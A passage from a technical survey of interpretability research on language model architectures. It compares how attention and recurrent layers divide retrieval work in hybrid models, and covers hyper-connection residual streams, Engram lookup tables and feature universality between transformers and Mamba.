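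With no attention heads left, all three models scored zero. Michalak and Abreu then repeated the text and the question in the prompt, so that a recurrent model could process the text again after the question, but the scores stayed at zero. Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with five of its 32 heads per layer, although the paper elsewhere reports that its score fell sharply to zero at six heads.

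### What the benchmark losses show

Michalak and Abreu also tested Jamba on MMLU and on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

| Attention heads kept | GLUE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per layer | −9.1 | about −6 |
| None | −6.6 | about −42 |

Michalak and Abreu conclude that attention specialises mainly in retrieval. The small GLUE loss offers some support, but guessing already scores about half on most GLUE tasks, so the scores could not fall far. The MMLU loss also fits, because that benchmark requires retrieval. But general damage to the model could produce the same loss, and they report no comparison with removing recurrent layers or random ones.

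*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the effects of removing layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Removing its six attention layers reduced MMLU accuracy from 48.9% to 21.4%, and removing its 18 recurrent layers reduced it to 25.0%, the score for guessing. Across five benchmarks, the model averaged 21.0% without its attention layers and 20.6% without six random layers, so a fall to chance on MMLU is weak evidence about what the missing layers do.

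Borobia and colleagues also measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on Wikipedia text. Removing attention multiplied perplexity by 82 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and by 3.2 in Falcon-H1-0.5B, which runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer. Removing the recurrent part multiplied it by about 35,200 in Qwen and 53 in Falcon. Ordinary prediction therefore depends more on recurrence than on attention in both models, but Qwen's attention layers seem to do more than occasional lookups.

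Removing attention from Qwen raised perplexity more than removing six random layers did, if one of the five random sets, which included layer 0, is excluded. Perplexity was 625 without attention and averaged 350 across the other four random sets. Including the layer 0 set brings the random average to 41,154. In Qwen, Borobia and colleagues also removed each layer's feed-forward part, which may account for some of the damage.

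### Attention as the aggregator in Zamba2

Bick and colleagues used a narrower intervention in Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. They wanted to know which layers do the aggregating, the step that selects the right item and passes it to the answer. They blocked the output of nine attention heads in layers 47 and 59 at the final position, but left the heads working at earlier positions and the Mamba-2 layers intact.

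MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on knowledge tests stayed at 70%. General damage would probably have lowered both, so this is much better evidence of a retrieval role than the Jamba result. It shows that the model relies heavily on attention for retrieval, but not that it relies on attention alone. Accuracy remained about 10 points above chance, and either other attention heads or the recurrent layers could have produced those points.

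Bick and colleagues also tested whether a recurrent layer can replace an aggregate head. They separately trained a Mamba-2 copy of each attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B, then assembled the copies into a model. It scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Restoring most layers made little difference or lowered the MMLU score, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only head 24 of that layer raised it to 44%.

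Separate training explains part of this failure. Llamba-8B scores 60.7% on MMLU without attention, so recurrent layers can evidently learn much of the aggregation this benchmark requires when the whole model trains together.

### Damaged inputs or missing training

Recurrent layers might fail to retrieve information without attention even if they could in principle do so. Removing attention changes the input to every later layer, as Michalak and Abreu acknowledge, so the recurrent layers may receive values they can't use. Or they may never have learned to retrieve because attention already did so during training. Repeating the prompt doesn't test either possibility well, because a second reading doesn't correct the layers' inputs or train them to retrieve.

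In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the problem of damaged inputs. They let Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context with every component working, then cleared either the recurrent state or attention's KV cache before asking the question.

With only the KV cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items in a dictionary or list, but with only the recurrent state they scored zero, even on short lists. For an instruction such as "answer only in French", the recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of the models' accuracy at using the right language, while the KV cache alone preserved about 1%. A model with only the KV cache could name French as the requested language and still reply in English.

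Clearing one memory is unnatural, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. The two contexts contained different dictionaries and different language instructions. In at least 99% of cases, the answer used the value from the KV cache's context and the language from the recurrent state's context. Both memories were intact, so damage cannot explain why the value came from attention. The recurrent state might still contain the value but have less influence on the answer.

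There is also good evidence that training matters. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, trained hybrids with 1.4 billion parameters that alternate recurrent layers with sliding-window attention, in which each query attends only to the most recent tokens. The models differed only in window size. On the simplest needle tasks at 131,000 tokens, models with shorter windows scored around 30%, while the model with a 2,048-token window scored close to zero.

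Cabannes and colleagues argue that a wide attention window covers most of the useful context during training, which puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn long-range retrieval. They tested this by switching randomly between windows of 128 and 2,048 tokens during training. The resulting model retrieved far better than one trained only with the wide window, even though both were tested with the wide window. These models have no global attention, so their recurrent layers were under more pressure to learn retrieval than those in Jamba.

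In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3.5-4B, which does have global attention. They let information pass from a document to a question by only one route at a time.

| Route from document to question | Original model | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and recurrence | 30.2% | 34.6% |
| Attention only | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Recurrence only | 5.1% | 5.0% |

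Ordinary fine-tuning improved the attention route and left the recurrent one unchanged. Lee and colleagues then added a training objective that blocked attention's access to the document. Accuracy through the recurrent route rose substantially, and overall accuracy was 3.9 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The division is therefore partly a result of training. The original model lost a third of its accuracy without the recurrent route. Attention alone preserved 50% of the accuracy on questions that required several pieces of evidence, compared with 60% on those that required one.

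### A hybrid with 20 attention heads

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* deliberately divided the roles between attention and recurrence. The method removes the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B one at a time and ranks them by how much each removal harms dictionary lookups. In the version tested most closely, the top 20 heads stay, recurrent heads replace the other 492, and the new model learns to imitate a full transformer.

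The hybrid found the right dictionary value 99.3% of the time. Its developers then removed one head at a time and called a head critical if accuracy fell below 70% without it. Eleven of the 20 attention heads were critical, compared with five of the 492 recurrent heads, so an attention head was about 54 times as likely to be critical.

Retrieval also depended on the recurrent heads. Removing one of them, head 22 in layer 9, reduced accuracy to 1.6%, about as low as removing the most important attention heads did. Shrinking the recurrent state from 64 to 8 numbers per channel lowered accuracy to 90.0%, and shrinking it to 4 lowered it to 72.6%. These results do not show whether the recurrent part finds values itself or only prepares information for attention.

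The attention heads also had an advantage in this comparison because the developers had selected them for the same task, so the Zamba2 result is better evidence of where ordinary training puts retrieval. The distilled models still show that a few attention heads are enough for retrieval. A version with none scored 13.2% on dictionary lookups, and one with ten scored 99.0%. Knowledge scores barely changed, with MMLU rising from 39.2% to 42.1%, so the version without attention had already learned most of what that benchmark required.

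### Recurrent layers that build the query

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) examined what the recurrent layers contribute when retrieval works. They gave Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers before each attention layer, while Granite uses Mamba-2 and fewer attention layers.

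In Qwen3.5-9B, the main lookup begins in attention layer 19. Zeng and colleagues paired prompts that had the same dictionary but different questions. At the final position, they copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19 from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of pairs, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying only the recurrent state of these three layers worked equally well, and copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

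These recurrent layers could have affected either the query in layer 19 or the keys it matches, so Zeng and colleagues removed the layers' contribution from each in turn. Attention favoured the right dictionary entry in only about half of the prompts when they removed the contribution from the query, but in all of them when they removed it from the keys. The recurrent layers thus help to build the query, which attention uses to find the value.

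Removing the three layers did not lower the 9B model's accuracy, because later attention layers recovered the answer. Removing the equivalent layers cut accuracy to 13% in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the smallest Granite model. A test that only removed components from the 9B model would not have revealed the three layers' role.

The same study reports that removing just the first recurrent layer, with all attention layers intact, cuts accuracy to 5% or less in the models tested. This drop does not by itself show that retrieval uses the layer's memory, because retrieval stayed perfect when Zeng and colleagues replaced the first three recurrent layers of the 9B model with a linear map that handles each token separately. The model needs these layers to put tokens into a usable form, but it does not need their memory of earlier tokens for this task.

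The query-building role seems to be similar across designs. Zeng and colleagues moved the query-building layers from Qwen3.5-9B into a Granite model with 7 billion parameters, using linear maps to translate between the two models' internal vectors. Granite's accuracy was zero without its own query-building layers and 94% with Qwen's. Accuracy fell to 18% when they disabled the recurrent computation in the transplanted layers.

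### Retrieval after the last attention layer

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) used questions that require two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to identify Alice before it can say where the ball is. In Nemotron-H, recurrent layers carried the information about Alice to the last attention layer, which did most of the conversion to "garden". Attention accounted for 95% of this conversion in the main test, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. This agrees with the division Zeng and colleagues found.

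Some recurrent layers come after the last attention layer, so anything they look up must come from their own memory. Kale and colleagues replaced the memory in these layers with memory from a story in which Alice is in the kitchen, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of the answer "kitchen" by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. When they changed the order of the facts, the answer depended on the person, not on the position in the list.

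This is the most direct evidence against complete segregation, though the effect is small. In normal operation, the swapped memory never changed the model's first choice, because attention had already put "garden" well ahead. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the swapped memory changed the first choice more often, in an additional 22% of stories for Nemotron-H.

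The effect also varies between closely related models. It appeared in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 but not in the 12-billion-parameter model from which NVIDIA derived that model. It was also absent in RecurrentGemma-9B, whose state has no key-value pairs for a query to search. Two of the three models that Michalak and Abreu tested are RecurrentGemma models, so their result may partly reflect one kind of recurrence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-4B also scored zero on exact lookups from its recurrent state alone, and its Gated DeltaNet layers do store such pairs.

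### Local and global attention layers

Many models without recurrence have a related division between local layers, where each query can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and global layers, where it can attend to the whole text. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a 4,096-token window in three of every four layers. gpt-oss-120b alternates 128-token windows with global attention, according to *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026).

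The design imposes part of this division. Both kinds of layer can retrieve from nearby text, but a local layer cannot directly read outside its window. A stack of local layers can, in principle, relay information further. Mistral 7B v0.1 has a 4,096-token window in every layer and a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens. However, *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) places its actual retrieval limit between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens, almost exactly one window.

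*INTRA* (2026) reports a similar limit in Llama-3.1-8B after converting all 32 layers to local attention. Widening the window from 575 to 4,096 tokens raised needle scores from 0.11 to 1.00 in texts of about 4,000 tokens, but only from 0 to 0.11 in texts of about 32,000. Global attention worked better when it was concentrated in fewer layers. With about the same total amount of attention, four layers that each kept half of their attention connections scored 0.92, while 16 layers that each kept an eighth scored 0.13.

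Models also don't need every global layer to attend to the full context. The *Puzzle* study limits some of gpt-oss-120b's global layers to 8,192 tokens, but reports that converting all of them usually seriously reduces quality. As in recurrent hybrids, a few layers seem to do most of the long-range retrieval.

How well the global attention layers retrieve distant information depends partly on the local layers around them. Cabannes and colleagues trained models that alternate local and global attention and found that wider local windows made long-range retrieval worse. The global layers could reach the whole text in every version, so the difference must come from how the models learned to use them.

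## Models with several residual streams or a lookup memory

In all the designs covered so far, every layer adds its output to one residual stream. Hyper-connections replace this stream with several parallel ones, and Engram adds entries from a large lookup table to the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses both, and each complicates methods that researchers developed for a single stream.

### What a single stream makes possible

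A standard transformer adds every component's output to one stream, and its output matrix is linear. Researchers can therefore split each logit into the direct contributions of each component, if they hold the scaling of the final normalisation fixed. For example, a logit of 5.5 for "Paris" might be the sum of 0.5 from the token's starting vector, 2 from one attention head and 3 from one feed-forward layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes this additive structure as critical to interpretability.

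It also makes the logit lens possible. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W to the residual stream after an earlier layer l:

P(l) = softmax(W norm(h(l)))

The result estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at layer l. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applied the lens to a 28-layer model that was instructed not to say a certain word. The word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21. It then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model disobeyed. The instruction seems to succeed or fail in the last six layers. A low probability in an early layer is harder to interpret, because the layer may hold the information in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

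### How hyper-connections work

A model with hyper-connections keeps n vectors for each token, x₁ to xₙ, and usually has four of them. At each sublayer (the attention or feed-forward part of a layer), it does the following:

1. It reads a weighted sum of the streams, u = Σⱼ rⱼ xⱼ.
2. It computes the sublayer's output, o = F(u).
3. It mixes the old streams and writes the output to them, xᵢ′ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ + wᵢ o.

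The read weights r, write weights w and mixing matrix M usually depend on the current streams, so they can differ between tokens. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, the update is the same as the ordinary residual update.

For example, suppose one stream holds the number 4 and another holds 2. With read weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the sublayer receives 3.5. Suppose it outputs 1, and the write weights are 1 and 0.2. If each stream keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's, the new streams are 3.8 + 1 = 4.8 and 2.2 + 0.2 = 2.4.

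Mixing can make training unstable because its effects multiply across sublayers. A matrix that enlarged the streams by 10% at each of the 86 sublayers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash would enlarge them about 3,600 times in total. *mHC* (2025) introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which require that

Mᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ = 1 for every row i, and Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ = 1 for every column j

Products of such matrices also satisfy these conditions, so repeated mixing cannot amplify the streams. The model approximately enforces the conditions by alternately rescaling rows and columns. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the read and write weights are also non-negative and bounded, so that signals do not cancel out.

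Contributions still add up in these models, but the sums now have weights. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, derive these weights for models without mixing. The output of sublayer k reaches a later sublayer j multiplied by

Σᵢ rᵢ(j) wᵢ(k)

In an ordinary transformer, this number is always 1. If an attention sublayer writes only to stream 1 and a later feed-forward layer reads only from stream 3, the number is 0, and the feed-forward layer cannot use the attention output directly. With mixing, the number also depends on every mixing matrix in between. The logit lens becomes ambiguous because researchers must choose one stream or decide how to combine all four.

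### Removing and restoring streams

In *Ablate and Rescue* (March 2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues tested whether the streams can replace one another. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two streams to zero at a given layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then restored one of the two streams and measured how much of that change it reversed. They kept the mixing matrices fixed throughout.

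Averaged over layers and the three possible partners, restoring stream 0 removed 79% of the damage, stream 2 76%, stream 3 73% and stream 1 61%. No stream was irreplaceable, though restoring only one left some of the damage. Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, because restoring either one recovers most of what the model loses without both.

The measure may overstate this redundancy. For small changes in the predictions, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two streams each shift the predictions equally far in the same direction, removing both does four times as much damage as removing one. Restoring either would then recover 75% of the damage, even if the streams held different information. Differences in recovery between streams are better evidence. When Peng and colleagues removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovered 82% of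 the damage and restoring stream 1 only 67%, although the two streams were fairly similar.

### Whether one stream dominates

In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (June 2026), Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov found a much more uneven division among streams. In small four-stream models, one stream soon supplied most of each sublayer's input and received most of its output. That stream's vector also grew much longer than the others.

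They then trained sparse crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe all four streams with one shared set of features. They assigned each feature to the stream where it was strongest. From layer 4 onward, most features belonged to the dominant stream. But a longer vector may need stronger features to reconstruct it, so this result could partly repeat the finding about length. The method also assigns a feature to one stream even if all four carry it almost equally.

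Alimaskina and colleagues trace the imbalance to the start of training, when all streams are identical copies. If one stream gains a small advantage, it receives more updates, grows larger and contributes more to later inputs. Giving each stream its own learned scaling at the start reduced the imbalance and generally improved the models' predictions.

In September, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. They converted the read or write weights at each sublayer into shares p that sum to 1, and calculated an effective number of streams:

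n_eff = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

This number is 4 when the shares are equal and 1 when one stream has everything. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, but the main stream changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominated reading at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 dominated it at 36 of the 42 in the second half.

The less-used streams still mattered. Keeping only the three largest read or write weights for each token raised perplexity by less than 3%, but keeping only two raised it by 12% to 14%. With only two write weights, the score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 58.2%.

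The studies disagree about whether a single stream dominates. Size alone may not explain this, because Peng and colleagues' model is much closer in size to the small models than to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, yet its streams were also fairly balanced. The measures also differ, since Alimaskina and colleagues relied mainly on weights, vector lengths and features, whereas the other two studies also intervened on the streams. A stream can receive little weight and still carry something the model needs. Removing the weaker streams from the small models would show whether those models depend on only one.

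### Whether streams need to mix

The studies agree more about mixing. In the small models, the mixing matrices beyond the early layers were close to the identity matrix, which leaves each stream separate. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, added streams to a trained single-stream model and saw some mixing matrices move towards the identity. With four streams, fixing all of them at the identity reduced the test loss from 1.35 to 1.33.

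In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replacing the mixing matrices in layers 22 to 42 with the identity raised perplexity by only 1.9%, but doing the same in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. But the early mixing hardly depends on the text. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each early matrix with its average over many tokens, perplexity rose by 0.2%. Researchers may therefore be able to trace contributions with one constant matrix per early sublayer and ignore mixing in the later ones.

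The 41% increase shows that this trained model depends on early mixing, but another model could learn to do without it. Zhang and colleagues trained 15-billion-parameter models from scratch to test which parts of the design help. In the table, the fixed read weights are all 1/4 and the fixed write weights are all 1.

| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
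| Single stream | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | Manifold-constrained | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Fixed | Manifold-constrained | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |

Adding constrained mixing to learned read and write weights gave almost no improvement. With fixed read and write weights, the constrained model did no better than a single stream. If the streams start as identical copies and each sublayer writes the same output to all of them, they stay identical, because mixing identical vectors with weights that sum to 1 leaves them unchanged, and the model is mathematically an ordinary transformer.

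The same comparison suggests that a model with several streams does not behave as if it had one, because the extra streams improved the loss when the model could select which streams to read from and write to. At least in large models, the streams seem to work as partly separate channels, with each sublayer using only some of them. Zhang and colleagues' version without mixing also restores simple addition within each stream, which makes the model easier to analyse. Tencent's Hy4-preview already uses four streams without mixing.

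### How Engram looks up short phrases

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram, a table of vectors for short token sequences. At a few chosen layers, the model takes the last two and the last three tokens and converts each sequence into row numbers using fixed formulas called hashes. It joins the vectors from those rows into one vector, e. Different sequences can share a row, so the model uses eight hashes for each sequence length to reduce confusion between them.

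A gate controls how much of the entry enters the residual stream h:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(K e) / √d)

The model adjusts α V e slightly by mixing in neighbouring positions, then adds the result to the stream. K and V are learned matrices, d is the length of h, and σ keeps the gate between 0 and 1. The entry depends only on the last few tokens, but the gate also depends on the context and can suppress an entry that does not fit. In a model with four streams, each stream has its own gate.

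Cheng and colleagues argue that looking up familiar phrases in a table saves early layers from piecing them together. They cite earlier work that translated a model's internal values at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. In layers 1 and 2, the values represented Wales as a country. By layer 5 they represented the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and they didn't represent Diana herself until layer 6. If a table supplied the phrase directly, the layers that normally assemble it could do other work, and the model would behave as if it were deeper.

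In this example, a three-token lookup at "Wales" can cover "Princess of Wales" but not "Diana", so attention still has to bring in her name from earlier in the text.

### Evidence that Engram makes a model effectively deeper

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram-27B with a mixture-of-experts model that has the same number of parameters in total and uses the same number per token. Engram-27B has a lookup table with 5.7 billion parameters and 55 routed experts per layer, compared with 72 in the other model. Both models have four residual streams, so the comparison isolates the effect of replacing some experts with a table.

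With the logit lens, predictions from Engram's early layers were closer to the model's final predictions. This fits the claim about depth, but the table could also produce the result more directly. After "Princess of", an entry might raise the probability of "Wales", which would improve early predictions even if the later layers did no additional work. The paper also describes the test as using one hidden state per layer, but the model has four streams, so the result may depend on how Cheng and colleagues combined them.

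The second test used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how similar every pair of examples is within each model, then measures how closely the two models' sets of similarities match. For the last tokens of named entities, layer 5 of Engram-27B was most similar to about layer 12 of the comparison model. This is better evidence that Engram recognises names in earlier layers, but it does not show what the model does with the layers this frees up.

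Benchmark results offer some indirect support. Engram-27B scored 55.9 instead of 50.9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and 30.7 instead of 28.3 on competition mathematics. In smaller models, a single Engram module worked best at layer 2 and less well in later layers. A more direct test would be to remove layers from an Engram model and check whether it still matches a deeper model without a table.

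### What the trained table contains

When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in a trained model, its scores on factual benchmarks fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while its reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81% and 93%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Setting its tables to zero lowered its accuracy on PopQA, a test about little-known people and works, by 36.8 points, from 52.4% to 15.6%. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. The same change lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar memory, by 12.9 points.

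These losses show that the trained models depend on their tables for facts, which ordinary GPT models retrieve mainly in feed-forward layers. But models can learn such facts without a table. On TriviaQA, another factual benchmark, the comparison model without a table scored 48.8, almost as high as Engram-27B's 50.7. Adding a table seems to change where the model stores much of its knowledge more than how much it knows.

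Chen and colleagues also reduced each number in the table to about one bit. With this compressed table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*. Its gate had been most open on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers" and almost closed on "The". Using the compressed table only to compute the gates did no measurable harm, but using it only for the values lowered the PopQA score by 4 points. The full compression did the most harm on questions about the least popular subjects, so the exact contents of the table matter for rare facts.

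### Random memory in image generation

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, tested whether a model needs meaningful table entries. Their model generates an image as a sequence of 256 tokens, each representing a small patch. They trained one version with an ordinary Engram table and another with a table of fixed random numbers. They measured image quality with FID, which is lower when the statistics of the generated images are closer to those of real images.

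The learned table gave an FID of 2.43 and the random one 2.53. The random version had a better Inception Score, 285 compared with 259. The model still depended on the pathway. In a quicker test on the version with a learned table, fully closing the gate raised FID from 4.89 to 115, while holding the gate at 0.10 lowered FID slightly to 4.49. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having an extra pathway rather than from what the table has learned.

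A random table still carries information, because the same short sequence always retrieves the same random vector and later layers can learn to recognise the sequence from it. The experiment shows that the model can do without learned entries, but its output may still depend on which sequence it looked up. Changing the tokens used for the lookup did alter the trained model's predictions, although tokens from an image of the same class worked no better than tokens from another class.

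### Whether the result carries over to text

The image result is a reason to doubt some of the text evidence. Switching off a trained pathway also badly damaged the image model, even though a model trained with random entries worked almost as well as one with learned entries. Large losses after removal therefore do not prove that a text model needed learned entries. Random entries might also be enough to recognise a phrase such as "Princess of Wales" early, and the claim about effective depth requires only that early recognition.

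Random entries are much less likely to be enough for rare facts. A random vector can identify the title *The Pianoplayers*, but the name of its author would have to be stored elsewhere in the model. Image patches such as sky or fur have no obvious equivalent of such facts. An image model of the same size without Engram also had a better FID, 2.02, so there was no gain from Engram for random entries to remove. Training a text model with a fixed random table, then testing it on PopQA and with the logit lens, would show how much of the table's value comes from storing facts and how much from recognising phrases.

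Text models do not always use such a table either. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two hybrid models with Mamba-2 layers, four residual streams and an Engram-style memory. Both learned to keep the memory's gates almost closed, with average values of at most 0.0031 after pretraining. Removing the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter table barely changed its loss. Vollmer suggests that the models made little use of the memory because the short convolutions in the early Mamba-2 layers already combined neighbouring tokens, and because too many sequences shared the same table rows.

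The gate may be another reason. In Vollmer's formula, it compares the residual stream with a learned vector that is the same for every lookup, whereas Engram's gate compares the stream with the retrieved entry. Vollmer's models therefore could not use the gate to block only the entries that didn't fit. The planned optimizer also never ran because of an error. These models show that adding a table does not guarantee that a model will store knowledge in it, but they are not a fair test of DeepSeek's design.

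## Whether different architectures learn the same features and circuits

Mamba recalls facts at the last token of the subject's name, as GPT models do, but it has no single component that does the job of their feed-forward layers. Whether the two recall facts "in the same way" depends on what has to match. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, points out that most research treats universality as one yes-or-no question, and splits it into parts that can have different answers. Five parts are useful for comparing architectures:

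1. Features: do both models represent the same properties of the text?
2. Algorithm: do both go through the same steps?
3. Component type: does the same kind of component carry out each step?
4. Depth: does the step happen equally far through the model?
5. Concentration: do a few components do the work, or many?

Two models can use the same algorithm but implement it differently. For example, Llama and Falcon-Mamba both gather information and then aggregate it, but Falcon-Mamba needs more units to do so.

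### Branches in vision networks

Image-recognition networks provided an early test of whether architecture determines which functions a network learns or only where they are located. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) examined layers split into branches, groups of neurons that cannot exchange information until the branches rejoin. AlexNet has two branches in its first two layers because its developers trained it on two graphics processors. During training, black-and-white edge detectors formed mostly in one branch and colour detectors in the other. The same split appeared when researchers retrained AlexNet, put two branches into other networks, or used a different set of photographs.

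InceptionV1 has similar groups in later layers. One layer has 256 neurons, and all nine of its detectors for black-and-white versus colour are among the 32 neurons of its smallest branch. If features landed in branches at random, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 100 million. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related features are in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The 1 in 100 million figure is somewhat too low, because it assumes that the researchers settled on the categories before looking at the branches.

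The smallest branch also looks at larger patches of the image than its neighbours, which might help explain why certain features gather there, but patch size can't be the whole explanation. Voss and colleagues point out that the two layers have similar features and the same arrangement of patch sizes, yet colour detectors gather in the small branch of one layer and curve detectors in the small branch of the other. They suspect a feedback loop in which the first half of a branch detects some curves, the second half learns features built from curves, and further curve detectors in the first half then become more useful.

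Voss and colleagues argue that branches reveal a grouping that networks have even without them. They analysed the strengths of the connections between the first two layers, which have no branches, in versions of InceptionV1. The largest factor separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to be fineness of detail. This suggested that a network with four branches would divide by fineness as well as colour, and a small four-branch network they built did. The successful prediction is better evidence than the odds, although it was tested only in one small network, in the layer closest to the image.

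### Heads and experts as branches

Attention heads and experts are also parallel branches of a layer, which cannot exchange information until the layer adds up their outputs. If branches only expose groups of neurons that would form anyway, a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model may have much the same functions, and the experts would just make some of those groups easier to find and remove.

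The comparison is limited because the feedback loop needs a first half and a second half that can adapt to each other, and an expert has only one layer of neurons. Every branch of an image network also processes every image, whereas an expert processes only the tokens routed to it, and load balancing may break up natural groups. The groups in experts seem much looser than those in InceptionV1, because the features that lead a router to choose an expert usually cover many subjects.

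However, Voss and colleagues saw the clearest specialisation in branches that were a small part of their layer, and an expert can be one of 128 in its layer. Researchers could test the idea by applying the same analysis of connections to a dense language model and checking whether its groups of neurons match the experts of a model trained on the same text.

### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

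*Towards Universality* provides the most careful evidence for shared features. It compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of each model. They then ran both models on a million tokens and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

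Researchers compared when features are active because feature directions are arbitrary. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), feature directions match only after a rotation, even between two training runs of the same design. A feature that points along (1, 0) in one run may point along (0, 1) in the other, with the other features turned by the same angle. Comparing raw directions would miss that features in the two runs respond to the same text.

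Two further comparisons show how high the correlation could be expected to go.

| Pythia-160M features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder trained on the same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M trained with another random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |

The correlation between features was only 0.02 lower between Pythia and Mamba than between Pythia and a retrained Pythia. More than 30% of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature with a correlation above 0.95. Repeating the experiment with RWKV, another recurrent architecture, supported the result. Individual neurons showed almost no correspondence between the architectures.

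The gap of 0.02 is probably a little too small, because Mamba has twice as many layers. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but about 295,000 in the retrained Pythia, and the best match from a larger pool tends to score higher by chance. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, which any model that reads the same tokens is likely to represent. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and ratings from a language model confirmed that simpler features matched better. But complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so architecture is not the main reason for their lower scores.

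### A second comparison with a weaker measure

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report even closer agreement. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded only whether each feature was active on a token. For two features, they calculated the Jaccard similarity:

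J = tokens on which both are active / tokens on which at least one is active

A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its best match in Pythia had a J above 0.35. Of the 12,288 features, 12,285 (99.98%) met this threshold.

However, the highest score for any feature was only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a J of 0.41 means that they coincide on 58% of the tokens where each is active, and a J of 0.35 means 52%, so nearly half of the tokens can differ even in "aligned" pairs. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores and did not compare the scores with those of random pairs. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would have a J of about 0.33. Sparse features should be active much less often, which would put 0.35 well above chance, but the paper doesn't report how often they are active.

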